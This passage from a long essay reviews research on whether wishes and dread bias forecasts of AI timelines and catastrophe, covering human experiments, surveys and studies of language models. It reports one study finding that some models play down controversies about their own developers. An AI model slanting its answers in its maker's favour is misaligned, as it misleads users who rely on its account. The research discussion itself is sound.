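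The affect heuristic can raise a catastrophe estimate even in someone who doesn't want a catastrophe and gains nothing by predicting one. An illustrator who resents AI for taking her commissions may find it easy to believe that AI will also kill everyone. An enthusiast who has just read about new medicines may lower his estimate, although an AI that can design medicines is not obviously safer. Desirability bias, by contrast, would lower both people's estimates. As with hopes, a survey that finds a link between disliking AI and fearing it doesn't show which came first.

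Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this research to human extinction in a 2008 essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He cited a study by Ganzach in which financial analysts tended to see each unfamiliar stock as simply good, with high returns and low risk, or simply bad. Among familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to pay more. Advanced AI is unfamiliar to everybody, so people may judge it as simply good or bad too.

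Yudkowsky described biases that push in both directions. People underrate dangers when they cannot recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. But a detailed story of disaster sounds more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. He also suspected that talk of everyone dying puts people into a different frame of mind, in which they wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive, something they would never say of a particular child. He did not test any of this on forecasts of AI, and he later became one of the best-known pessimists about it. He closed with a warning that applies to both optimists and pessimists. Any unwelcome truth will look like the product of some known bias, so a critic should find the factual mistakes in an argument before explaining the psychology of the person who made it.

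### Believing 5% and saying 10%

Unequal costs can also lead to cautionary reporting without any change in belief. Suppose a forecaster advising a government privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% but isn't certain of this figure. She thinks a far better analysis would give 5% with probability 0.55, 1% with probability 0.25 and 10% with probability 0.2, which averages 5%. Each percentage point by which her report turns out too high wastes one unit of public money. The table shows the expected cost of three possible reports, first if each point too low also costs one unit, and then if it costs ten.

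| She reports | Both errors cost the same | A false reassurance costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 40 |
| 5% | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |

A forecaster who believes the probability of disaster is 5% should report 5% if a false reassurance and a false alarm are equally bad. Once a false reassurance is more than four times as bad, she should report 10%, though she still believes 5%. If false alarms were the worse error, the same reasoning would lead her to report 1%, again without changing her belief.

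Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 5% chance of happening but reports 10% out of caution. A minister who takes 10% as her belief and doubles it to be safe will plan for 20%, applying the same caution twice. It would be better for the forecaster to report 5% and for the minister to weigh the consequences.

A bet would normally reveal the difference between her belief and her report. If she believed an ordinary disaster had a 5% chance of happening but reported 10%, she would pay £5, not £10, for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. A ticket that pays out after human extinction is worthless, so researchers would have to compare what she tells the government with what she says in confidence, when no decision depends on her answer.

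The orchard studies don't show whether the people who advised the farmer deliberately did what this forecaster does or whether the possible loss changed what they believed. Bottom and Paese's 1999 bargaining experiment suggests that beliefs can also shift when one kind of error is worse than the other. Pairs of participants negotiated the price of a used truck, and each privately wrote down what they thought the other's limit was. These guesses were biased in the direction that helped the guesser bargain, although the opponent never saw them. After both sides revealed their real limits, several people still trusted their own guess and concluded that the opponent was lying.

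### What this means for catastrophe estimates

The experiments suggest that dread lowers estimates of a disaster when the danger is close and personal, the evidence is hard to read and nothing can be done, and raises them when somebody can still act on the estimate. An AI catastrophe partly fits both descriptions. It would kill the forecaster too, the evidence is very ambiguous, and most people can do little to prevent it, but governments and companies can still act. Two people with the same evidence and the same dread might therefore err in opposite directions, depending on whether they think anyone will act on their estimates.

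The accounts make different, testable predictions. If denial lowers estimates, people who feel threatened and powerless should give lower estimates than people with the same evidence who feel neither, and the gap should shrink where the evidence is clear. If people raise their estimates because underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, the same person should give a higher figure to a safety panel than in an anonymous survey that nobody will act on. If people rely on the affect heuristic, those who dislike AI should expect less benefit from it as well as more danger. The affect heuristic does not easily explain why someone would expect both enormous benefits and a serious chance of extinction.

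The measured effects of dread on stated probabilities are only a few percentage points. Like the effects of wishes in the darts experiments, they are far too small to explain the difference between an estimate of 1% and one of 25%, although the dread in these studies was also mild.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that when a possibility is frightening enough, people stop attending to how likely it is and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. If they are right, how strongly someone demands a halt to all AI development is a poor guide to whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

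## Experiments that varied how desirable an AI future was

Turing suspected that people doubt thinking machines because they dread them, but he had no experiment to support this. Meikle (2018) ran experiments on the question in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, predicting that people would accept that AI is improving fast but reject its unpleasant implications. In three of his six studies, he randomly gave people either a more welcome or a less welcome version of a claim about AI and asked them to rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

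Meikle and Bonner later published *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page journal article based on this work. An April 2024 University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, mentions two experiments with several hundred Americans. It reports that people reject unwelcome implications even when they chose the rate of progress themselves, which matches the design of a dissertation study about chimpanzees. But the release also quotes a question that is not in the dissertation, in which people imagine AI matching human intelligence in 20 years and say how positive they feel about that future. The article therefore seems to include new material, and its figures may differ from the dissertation's.

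### Good and bad endings

Meikle asked 639 people to rate four claims about the future. One group read the claims alone, another read them with a good consequence added, and a third read them with a bad one. Before rating each claim, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it were true.

| Claim | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, machines can do most tasks that people do today | People are free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
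| By 2040, every car on the road drives itself | Passengers can sleep, eat or watch films | People are no longer allowed to drive |
| By 2080, computers are far more capable than people in every way | They can solve problems such as world hunger | They can govern people |
| By 2080, robots have meaningful relationships with people | They keep lonely people company | They replace some human friends |

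Average agreement was 3.66 for claims with bad endings, 4.15 for claims with good endings and 4.16 for claims with no ending. The difference between bad endings and no ending was *d* = 0.39, about the same size as the effect of welcome polls in the 2016 election study. Meikle also measured people's general optimism, which had no significant effect on their ratings.

If the ratings measure belief, participants resisted bad news but did not inflate good news. Engelmann and colleagues found much the same asymmetry between monetary losses and gains.

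The endings can change how probable a claim is as well as how pleasant it is. "Every car drives itself and the law forbids people to drive" cannot be more probable than "every car drives itself," so an unbiased person should usually agree with it less. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. She thinks that if they can, there is a 60% chance of mass unemployment and a 90% chance that people will have more freedom to pursue their passions. She should then give the version with the bad ending 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and the version with the good ending 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, a 15-point difference that does not come from desirability bias.

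Several of Meikle's bad endings seem to add more to the claim than the good ones do. Passengers in a self-driving car can sleep or watch a film, while a ban on human driving would need a new law. A computer that is better than people at everything could probably help with world hunger, but it could govern people only if they let it or failed to stop it.

A good ending should also lower agreement a little, because it too adds something that might not happen. Agreement did not fall. The pleasant ending may have raised ratings by just enough to hide the drop, or participants may have ignored the good endings because they were so unsurprising. Either explanation fits the results, so the study is weak evidence that people do not inflate good news.

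People can also use agreement to express approval. Someone who has just written a paragraph about how miserable mass unemployment would make her may choose a low number to show that she opposes it. Meikle does not report ratings of how much people wanted each future, so it is also unclear how much the endings changed what they wanted.

### Jobs by 2055 or by 4516

In Meikle's last study, some of the 909 participants read that machines would help people with 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018, and the others read that machines would replace people in that many jobs. Within each version, the number then grew by 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50% a year. Participants spent three minutes writing about the good or bad sides of such a world. They then rated a claim that by a certain year machines would help with essentially all jobs, bringing prosperity and free time, or a claim that machines would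 replace people in essentially all jobs, bringing unemployment and poverty.

Agreement averaged 4.09 for the desirable future and 3.48 for the aversive one (*d* = 0.34). Meikle included no neutral version, so the study can't show whether desirability raised agreement or aversiveness lowered it. The two claims also differ a great deal in content. Machines that help with every job are a smaller change than machines that replace every worker. And since a world where machines do all the work might be rich, people could have reasons other than dread to doubt that it will be poor.

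The dates in this study help check whether the ratings reflect probabilities. The claim was about the year 4516 for people who read about slow growth, 2101 for those who read about 10% growth and 2055 for those who read about 50% growth. Anything that happens by 2055 has also happened by 4516, so anyone thinking in probabilities should be at least as confident about the later date, and usually much more so. Yet average agreement was only 0.36 points higher for 4516 (3.99) than for 2055 (3.63), while switching from the bad future to the good one raised it by 0.61 points.

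Each person saw only one date, which makes dates easier to overlook. Some people may also think that machines will never do every job, so the date makes no difference to them. Even so, a scale on which ratings barely change when the date moves by 25 centuries is a poor measure of probability, and a half-point gap on it can't be converted into percentage points. Agreeing or disagreeing with an unqualified claim about the future is also closer to predicting an outcome than to judging its probability, and in card games wishes affected predictions but hardly affected stated probabilities.

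Meikle expected people to resist unpleasant futures more strongly when growth was faster, but he found no significant interaction (*p* = 0.28). He suggests that the sample may have been too small. An apparent error in the materials also weakens the test. At the 50% annual growth rate that people had just read, 50,000 jobs become 125 million by 2038, rather than 2055, the year given in the claim.

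### Computers, humans and chimpanzees

Another study, with 802 people, did not attach endings to claims. Participants rated how computers compared with humans in intelligence, defined as the ability to accomplish complex goals, on a scale from humans being a million times more intelligent to computers being a million times more intelligent. They then chose how fast computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year, and Meikle's program calculated what their two answers implied for 50 years ahead. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with this conclusion. A second group answered the same questions with the word "chimpanzees" in place of "humans".

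People agreed less with the conclusions about humans (4.29) than with those about chimpanzees (4.54), a *d* of only about 0.16. As Meikle had predicted, the gap was larger among people who chose a growth rate of 50% or more. These 318 people's agreement averaged 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees, a *d* of about 0.36.

That group matters because of how the growth rates compound. At 50% a year, computers become about 640 million times more intelligent in 50 years, so they end up ahead from any of the starting points. At 1% a year, they become only 1.6 times more intelligent, so anyone who started with humans ahead learned that humans would stay ahead and had no unpleasant conclusion to reject. If the two groups chose growth rates similarly, the gap among the other 484 people was only about 0.03 points. This fits Meikle's account that people resist the conclusion when it threatens human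 superiority.

But an unbiased person who is unsure of her assumptions has reason to doubt the conclusion about humans more than the one about chimpanzees. Suppose she estimates that computers' intelligence grows 50% a year but thinks 25% is almost as likely. If she said that humans are a million times more intelligent than computers, then at 25% a year humans will still be 14 times more intelligent after 50 years, so she should hesitate to accept that computers will be ahead. If she said that chimpanzees are only 100 times more intelligent than computers, then computers will easily overtake them at either rate.

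The comparison among the 318 people is also weakened by the order of the steps. They chose their growth rate after Meikle had randomly assigned them to think about humans or chimpanzees, so the people who chose high rates in the two groups may differ in other ways. Meikle also concedes that some participants may not think human and computer intelligence lie on a single scale. They could reasonably reject a claim that computers will be 600,000 times more intelligent than anyone, because it is hard to say what that would mean.

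All three studies recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants earned 10 cents for the chimpanzee study and 30 cents for each of the others, with no bonus for accuracy. About 60% were women, and the average age was in the mid-thirties. They answered before chatbots were widely used, and probably few had thought much about when AI would reach human level. The results are evidence of how the American public reacted to brief claims about AI around 2017, and may not apply to people who forecast AI seriously.

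### A rival explanation: underestimating growth

Meikle proposed that people might also expect too little of AI because of *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how large something becomes when it keeps growing by a fixed percentage. For example, the number of jobs done by machines would take about 2,500 years to reach 125 million if it rose by 50,000 a year, but only about 82 years if it grew by 10% a year. Someone who imagines steady additions when growth is really exponential will expect advanced AI far too late, whatever they hope for.

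Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, the balance of a $1 bank deposit after 20 and 40 years of interest. The interest rate varied by group from 10% to 500%. At 10%, 61% of people guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50%, 98% guessed too low for 20 years and everyone did for 40 years. The correct balance after 20 years at 50% is $3,325, and the median error was $3,285.

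Even an expert on the bias can underestimate this kind of growth. In the press release, Meikle says that a penny doubled 64 times becomes more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

Growth bias and desirability bias can produce the same late timeline in someone who dreads AI, so a late timeline is not evidence of dread. Randomisation separates the two biases, because people who read good endings and people who read bad ones should be equally poor at extrapolating. Growth bias therefore does not explain why the two groups disagreed. Nor is it needed to explain why people doubted the 2055 date more than the 4516 date, since the earlier date is a stronger claim.

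Whether growth bias applies to AI depends on what is growing. The power of computer chips has grown exponentially for decades, but a chip twice as fast does not make an AI system twice as able to do a lawyer's job. Someone who expects steady progress in AI despite exponential growth in computing may be making a reasonable judgment about how the two are connected.

People can also expect too little of AI because they have missed recent news. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks, some of which they could already do. A program had beaten professional poker players earlier that year, but the median answer for that task was 2020, and 7% said it would never happen. The median answer for identifying cancers in patients was 2030, although Meikle counts that as achieved in 2016. Most people who put the poker victory in the future had probably not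 heard about it, which would explain their answers without wishes or bad arithmetic. Meikle notes that people may be well informed about tasks he did not ask about.

Meikle found that the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. He had predicted the opposite, on the assumption that people dread advanced AI and underestimate exponential growth. He asked each of 388 people one of two questions that earlier researchers had asked AI experts. One was about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and the other was about computers that can pass for human in an hour of typed conversation.

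| Milestone | Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most human professions | Public, 2017 | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Most human professions | Experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Passing for human for an hour | Public, 2017 | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Passing for human for an hour | Experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

The comparison isn't quite fair because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and, as Meikle acknowledges, might have given earlier dates by 2017. However, the 2016 survey of AI researchers gave 2061, though it used a more demanding definition. The two expert samples were also small, with 170 and 21 people. But if the biases were delaying the public's forecasts by decades, something else must have been bringing them forward by even more. Meikle suggests that experts pay more attention to the obstacles because they know the technology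 better.

Meikle also treats experts as the standard for accuracy, which is risky. In a pilot study, 100 people gave a median of 2055 for when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told Meikle that he was more pessimistic than most experts and thought it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. At the end of 2025, human drivers still covered the great majority of those miles.

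### An experiment without these faults

A better experiment would, like the card experiments, vary only how much people wanted a claim to be true. Researchers could ask people for the probability that an AI system will pass a particular test within a few months. One group would receive $100 if a system passes, a second would start with $100 and lose it if a system passes, and for a third the $100 would depend on a coin toss. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether people raise their estimates for outcomes they want, lower them for outcomes they don't want, or both, which Meikle's studies could not establish.

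Participants would also need a reward for accuracy, but those who stand to win $100 might then hedge by giving a low probability, as some of Engelmann and colleagues' participants may have done. Researchers can prevent this by drawing lots after the test date and paying each person either the $100 prize or the accuracy reward, so that nobody can use one payment to insure against losing the other.

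Money is a weak substitute for hopes about the future of humanity, and it is harder to use for claims about the 2040s. For such claims, researchers could vary the consequences of AI without changing how hard it is to build. Half of the participants could imagine living in a small country whose government has promised to share the profits of automation with everyone, and the other half could imagine one with no such promise. Everyone would then estimate the probability that, by 2040, a machine *anywhere in the world* will be able to do most jobs. A small country's welfare policy has almost no effect on what engineers elsewhere can build, so an unbiased person would give the same answer in both cases. Participants should also rate how much they want such machines, because the experiment can't test for desirability bias unless the promise changes that.

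The experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of desirability with a *d* of 0.2, the size found in the pooled results from natural settings. Forecasts of AI probably vary more than answers about darts or trivia. If their standard deviation is twice as large, the same shift in probability has a *d* of 0.1, and each group needs about 1,600 people. Asking people for a forecast before and after making the outcome desirable would reduce these numbers, because each person's change varies less than the forecasts themselves. This would help most with professional forecasters and AI researchers, who are too few for large groups.

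Larger experiments on attitudes to AI exist, but they vary something other than how desirable an AI future is. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes one in which researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned, but they still worried more about present harms such as bias and disinformation. The accounts may also have given participants information, and concern doesn't measure probability, since a person can worry more about an event while still considering it very unlikely.

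### Wishful thinking in language models

People now also use large language models to make forecasts, assess risks and plan projects. A model's answer to a question about AI may reflect a bias it picked up from human writing or from its developer's training. Models are also easier to test than people, because researchers can ask the same model for a forecast thousands of times, giving it a reason to want the outcome in only some of the trials, and the model need not remember its earlier answers.

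*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) varied how desirable outcomes were in probability games, natural disasters and sports events. In the first experiment, only two models showed wishful thinking, and only when told to play a character in a sports scenario. None showed it in mathematical problems. In the second, wishful thinking appeared in logical problems only if the prompt explicitly described a hopeful state of mind. A model playing a hopeful fan is imitating how fans talk, so these results show that prompts can produce wishful answers, which models otherwise rarely give. A user who tells a model he is excited about AI before asking for a timeline might therefore get a different answer, but the experiments did not include forecasts of AI.

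Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report a much more common bias, but their measure does not support the conclusion they draw from it. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. The score for each scenario is

score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

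and Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive average scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. Two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

The formula is the same as adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so it treats success and failure alike.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Cho and Koshiyama's label |
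|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | +20 | Optimistic |
| 70% | 50% | +20 | Optimistic |
| 85% | 15% | 0 | No bias |
| 70% | 15% | −15 | Pessimistic |

The model in the first row expects failure, yet it gets the same score as the model in the second row. The last row is Cho and Koshiyama's own example of a distorted judgment about a startup. The score therefore measures whether a model gives probabilities that are too high or too low for whichever outcome the question mentions, which is a real fault but is different from optimism.

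This fault still matters for forecasts of AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average score of 10. A model with the fault might give a 15% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and a 95% chance that it won't, which add up to 110%. A user who asked only one of the two questions would not notice the problem. Dividing each answer by their sum would put the chance of catastrophe at 13.6%. The size of the error at such low probabilities is uncertain, because Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with reasonable probabilities between 20% and 80%.

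Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. After training, the score fell for all five models in Alibaba's Qwen family and rose for all four in Meta's Llama family. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it, much as people in card games report the known proportion of marked cards.

*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to testing wishful thinking about AI. Models read a post and estimated the probability that large language models will lead to AGI by 2035. Some versions of the post tagged an AI company, to see whether a model gave a higher estimate when the post tagged its own developer. Each model gave 3,000 answers with no tag, 3,000 with its developer's tag and 15,000 with other companies' tags. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI.

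This rules out a noticeable loyalty effect from the tag in those two models, but not a general bias in favour of AI. If training had made a model too optimistic about AI in general, its estimate would be too high whichever tag was used, and also with no tag. Detecting that would require comparing models trained differently, or comparing the same model's forecasts with what later happened.

Some models do favour their developers in other ways. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models discuss controversies about their own makers as openly as those about other companies. Some companies' models, but not all, played down their own maker's controversies. The bias was too subtle to notice in ordinary conversations and appeared only in statistical tests on many answers. It is not known whether developers caused it deliberately. None of these answers were forecasts, but someone who asks a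 chatbot how dangerous its own maker's systems are would be wise to ask models from several other companies too.

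## Whether people who want advanced AI expect it sooner

Few researchers have run experiments on hopes for AI, so most of the evidence about timelines comes from existing published forecasts and surveys. To test whether hopes influenced those forecasts, researchers need some sign of how much each forecaster wanted AI to arrive soon. Age is one possible sign, because a seventy-year-old who hopes to benefit from a technology needs it sooner than a thirty-year-old does.

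### Just in time

Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They expected the first superhuman AI to work out how, so anyone who survived until then could live forever. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates people had publicly predicted for this breakthrough with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks wrote that the two matched for every person. Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data, so nobody can check his claim.

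Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned the story into a law in a 2007 essay, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had seen the same hope attached to other technologies. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the "singularity", the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to picture. Assuming everyone lived to 100, half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime. That is short of the "most" in Kelly's law, even though few people live to 100.

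Kelly's law is weaker than Maes's claim. She said that the dates bunched at the end of life, while his law requires only that they fall before it, which is true of almost any date a young forecaster might give. Someone aged 30 in 2016 who gave 2061, the median answer in that year's survey of AI researchers, would be 75 by then, so her forecast would fit the law whether or not she wanted AI. Kelly also suggested that the pattern could arise without wishful thinking, because people struggle to imagine the world after their own death and so place whatever they can imagine before it.

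Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested Maes's version using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and using his judgment on phrases such as "during this century". He and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death, and they concluded that the law was false.

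They did not work out how many dates would fall in that window by chance. If the dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the predictor's death to 30 years after it, 18% of them, or about 10 of the 55, would fall in the window. If they were spread more widely, fewer would. The forecasts may therefore cluster slightly around the end of the predictor's life, but they are far from the perfect match that Brooks described.

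AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on the same collection, the correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI. The correlation was −0.017. It would be −1 if everyone expected AI in the year of their own death and expected to live to the same age, because each extra year of age would then shorten the predicted wait by a year. If ages had a standard deviation of 15 years and predicted waits one of 30, a correlation of −0.017 would mean that someone ten years older expected AI about four months sooner on average, rather than ten years sooner.

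The test is rough, though, because with about 55 predictions, chance alone can move a correlation by up to 0.27 in either direction, so a modest effect of age could go unnoticed. Older people may also expect AI later because many of them lived through the "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation after promising too much. The caution they learned could cancel out their stronger motive to expect AI soon. AI Impacts acknowledges that some other effect may be hiding the law.

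AI Impacts also thinks that the law may hold only for some technologies. People supposedly make these forecasts because they want to avoid dying, so the effect should be strongest for technologies that might save them directly, such as mind uploading. Human-level AI would not obviously do that, but Maes's colleagues thought that advanced AI would quickly lead to uploading, and anyone who believes this would have the same motive to expect AI soon. A fairer test would measure the effect of age separately among people who expect AI to end ageing or death. Neither AI Impacts nor Armstrong and Sotala separated forecasters in this way.

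### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and this time found weak support. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. One explanation is that forecasters who give such a date gain credit for working on something that will soon matter, while nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. This motive would affect the forecasts people state equally, whether they dread AI or long for it.

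Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to AI timelines because experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column they took to mean "expert" recorded how a person had reached the prediction, and its label "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and outsiders who relied on experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The error does not affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law, which did not use that column.

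Armstrong then reworked the figures with AI Impacts' own grouping of the forecasters.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists expected AI sooner than the other two groups did, and they presumably also want it more. Desirability bias could produce this pattern, but so could selection, if people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI research. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

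### Panels that rate both the wish and the likelihood

In some studies, the same people rate how much they want an outcome and how likely they think it is. Many of these are Delphi studies, which survey a panel in several rounds and show members the group's answers between rounds. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. Panellists gave higher probabilities to projections they found desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The gap shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

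The gap can shrink without any panellist correcting for their wishes. Suppose that five keen panellists put the probability of a projection at 60% and five wary ones put it at 40%. Each sees the group average of 50% and moves halfway towards it, so the gap falls from 20 points to 10. If all ten had been keen, the average would have been 60% and nobody would have moved. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (Winkler and Moser, 2016) fits this picture, since it treats desirability bias as a problem of first estimates and the bandwagon effect as a problem of later rounds. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer when a panel shares a strong wish, as a panel of AI developers easily could.

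*What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* (Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues, 2022) reports enough detail to show why such correlations are hard to interpret. In March 2021, 108 people who worked at least partly from home rated 35 scenarios about remote work on how desirable each was (from −3 to +3), how common it already was, and how common they expected it to be in 2030. Desirability correlated at 0.33 with the ratings for the present and at 0.43 with those for 2030.

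Across two of the scenarios, people expected the more desirable use of AI to spread further. AI that takes the minutes and supplies information during meetings had an average desirability of 0.9, and people expected it to spread from 6% to 56%. Evaluation of employees by an algorithm, with no human involved, averaged −2.2, and they expected it to spread from 12% to 40%.

Kauffeld and colleagues read the rise from 0.33 to 0.43 as optimism about the future. Desirability bias could produce it, since people know less about 2030 than about the present, so their wishes can influence their answers more. But employers also tend to adopt arrangements that their staff want, and an unbiased person would take this into account. The correlation for the present could also arise without bias, since someone whose employer already handles remote work well may both like it and think it common.

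Most importantly, the desirable and undesirable scenarios described different things. Across the published averages for the 35 scenarios, desirability and the 2030 rating correlate at about 0.79, so much of the agreement comes from differences between the scenarios. In one of the worst-rated scenarios, employers photographed staff by webcam every ten minutes to check that they were at their desks. People put this at 27% for 2030, but they could have chosen a low figure because few employers would bother or because it might be illegal. To isolate the effect of desirability, researchers would have to compare people who want the same scenario to different degrees but know the same things about it. The same objection applies to Ecken and colleagues, whose neutral, desirable and undesirable projections also described different things.

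### Good and soon

AI Impacts' discussion of the Maes-Garreau law ends by proposing a simpler test, which is to correlate the belief that human-level AI will be good for society with the belief that it will come soon. AI Impacts has the data for this, since its survey asks when AI will reach human level and how good or bad the consequences may be, as its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* explains. The correlation does not seem to appear in AI Impacts' published accounts of its surveys, including the one it released in September 2026, or in the Forecasting Research Institute's published results from its expert panel, though somebody may have calculated it elsewhere.

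A survey of 1,580 researchers would measure the correlation between wanting advanced AI and expecting it sooner to within about 0.05, if the correlation is near zero. The estimate would be less precise if each researcher saw only some of the questions. The analysis would have to compare people who answered the same form of the timeline question, because the form alone can change the forecast date by 17 years.

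The answer would be harder to interpret. Someone who expects human-level AI within five years may think that this leaves too little time to make it safe, and so expect it to turn out badly. Someone who expects it in 2080 has less reason to worry. This unbiased reasoning would lead people who expect AI sooner to expect worse outcomes, which is the opposite of the pattern desirability bias would produce, so a correlation of zero could mean that the two had cancelled out. Expecting fast progress does not make people happy about it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

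Asking people what they want would measure their wishes more directly than asking what consequences they expect. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic with faster progress and 34% with slower progress, or about 540 people in each group. If all of them also gave a date for advanced AI, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.17, which is smaller than the average effect of wishes on probabilities in darts games and other natural settings. Even then, people who think AI is far away might want faster progress for that reason, which would again hide a bias.

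Ordinary hopes could explain only a small part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The odds differ by a factor of about ten, whereas hopes shifted the odds by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 in the darts experiments. Forecasters often disagree because they define AGI differently, but that does not explain this gap, because a solution to a listed problem is a fairly clear event.

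### Other people's jobs

People often say that workers expect machines to take other people's jobs before their own. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey seem to have done the same, since they expected machines to take over AI research later than truck driving, retail sales or surgery. People may be protecting their income and pride. Turing expected intellectuals to resist the idea of thinking machines most strongly, for much the same reason.

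Workers also know more about their own jobs than outsiders do. An outsider thinks a translator turns one text into another, but the translator also spends part of her day asking clients what they meant and refusing to guess when a contract is ambiguous. If outsiders overlook the difficult parts of every job, everyone will expect their own job to last longest, and they may be right about their own and wrong about the others. The researchers' answers about AI in general suggest that the level of detail matters. In the December 2024 survey, their 50% date was 56 years later for every *occupation* than for every *task*, and Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Perhaps people remember more of what a job involves when they picture a whole occupation, as they do when they think about their own.

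People who have left a profession could help separate the two explanations, because they have the knowledge without the stake. Suppose a survey asks when machines will be able to do a translator's job, and outsiders say 2035 while working translators say 2050. Both explanations fit those answers, but former translators would answer closer to 2050 if knowledge explains the gap and closer to 2035 if the stake does.

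| Who answers | If translators know better | If translators protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 2035 | 2035 |
| Working translators | 2050 | 2050 |
| Former translators | 2050 | 2035 |

The comparison would fail if translators had left the profession because they expected machines to replace them, so researchers would need former translators who left for other reasons, such as retirement.

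AI researchers have conflicting interests. A researcher may fear losing her job to a machine but also want machines to speed up her field. Some of the 2025 interviews are hard to reconcile with a general refusal to face the prospect of automation, since nobody would call the automation of AI research urgent while thinking it was generations away. But the 25 leading researchers interviewed are not a representative sample of the profession, and by 2025 they had seen AI systems write a great deal of code. That new evidence could explain why their answers differ from those of 2016, whatever they hoped for.

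### Which way the forecasts missed

If a general wish for AI had strongly influenced timelines, most forecasts should have been too early. Some were, including 15 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection that had failed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s.

But that count could only include forecasts that were too early. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive by 1990 had visibly failed by 2012, but a 1970 prediction that it would arrive in 2150 could not have been on the list even if it was a century too late, because it will look wrong only if AI arrives well before 2150. The 15 failures show that some people were too hopeful, but not how many were too gloomy.

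Surveys repeated over several years give better evidence because they include people at both extremes. The table shows the year by which researchers in AI Impacts' four surveys saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, according to Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
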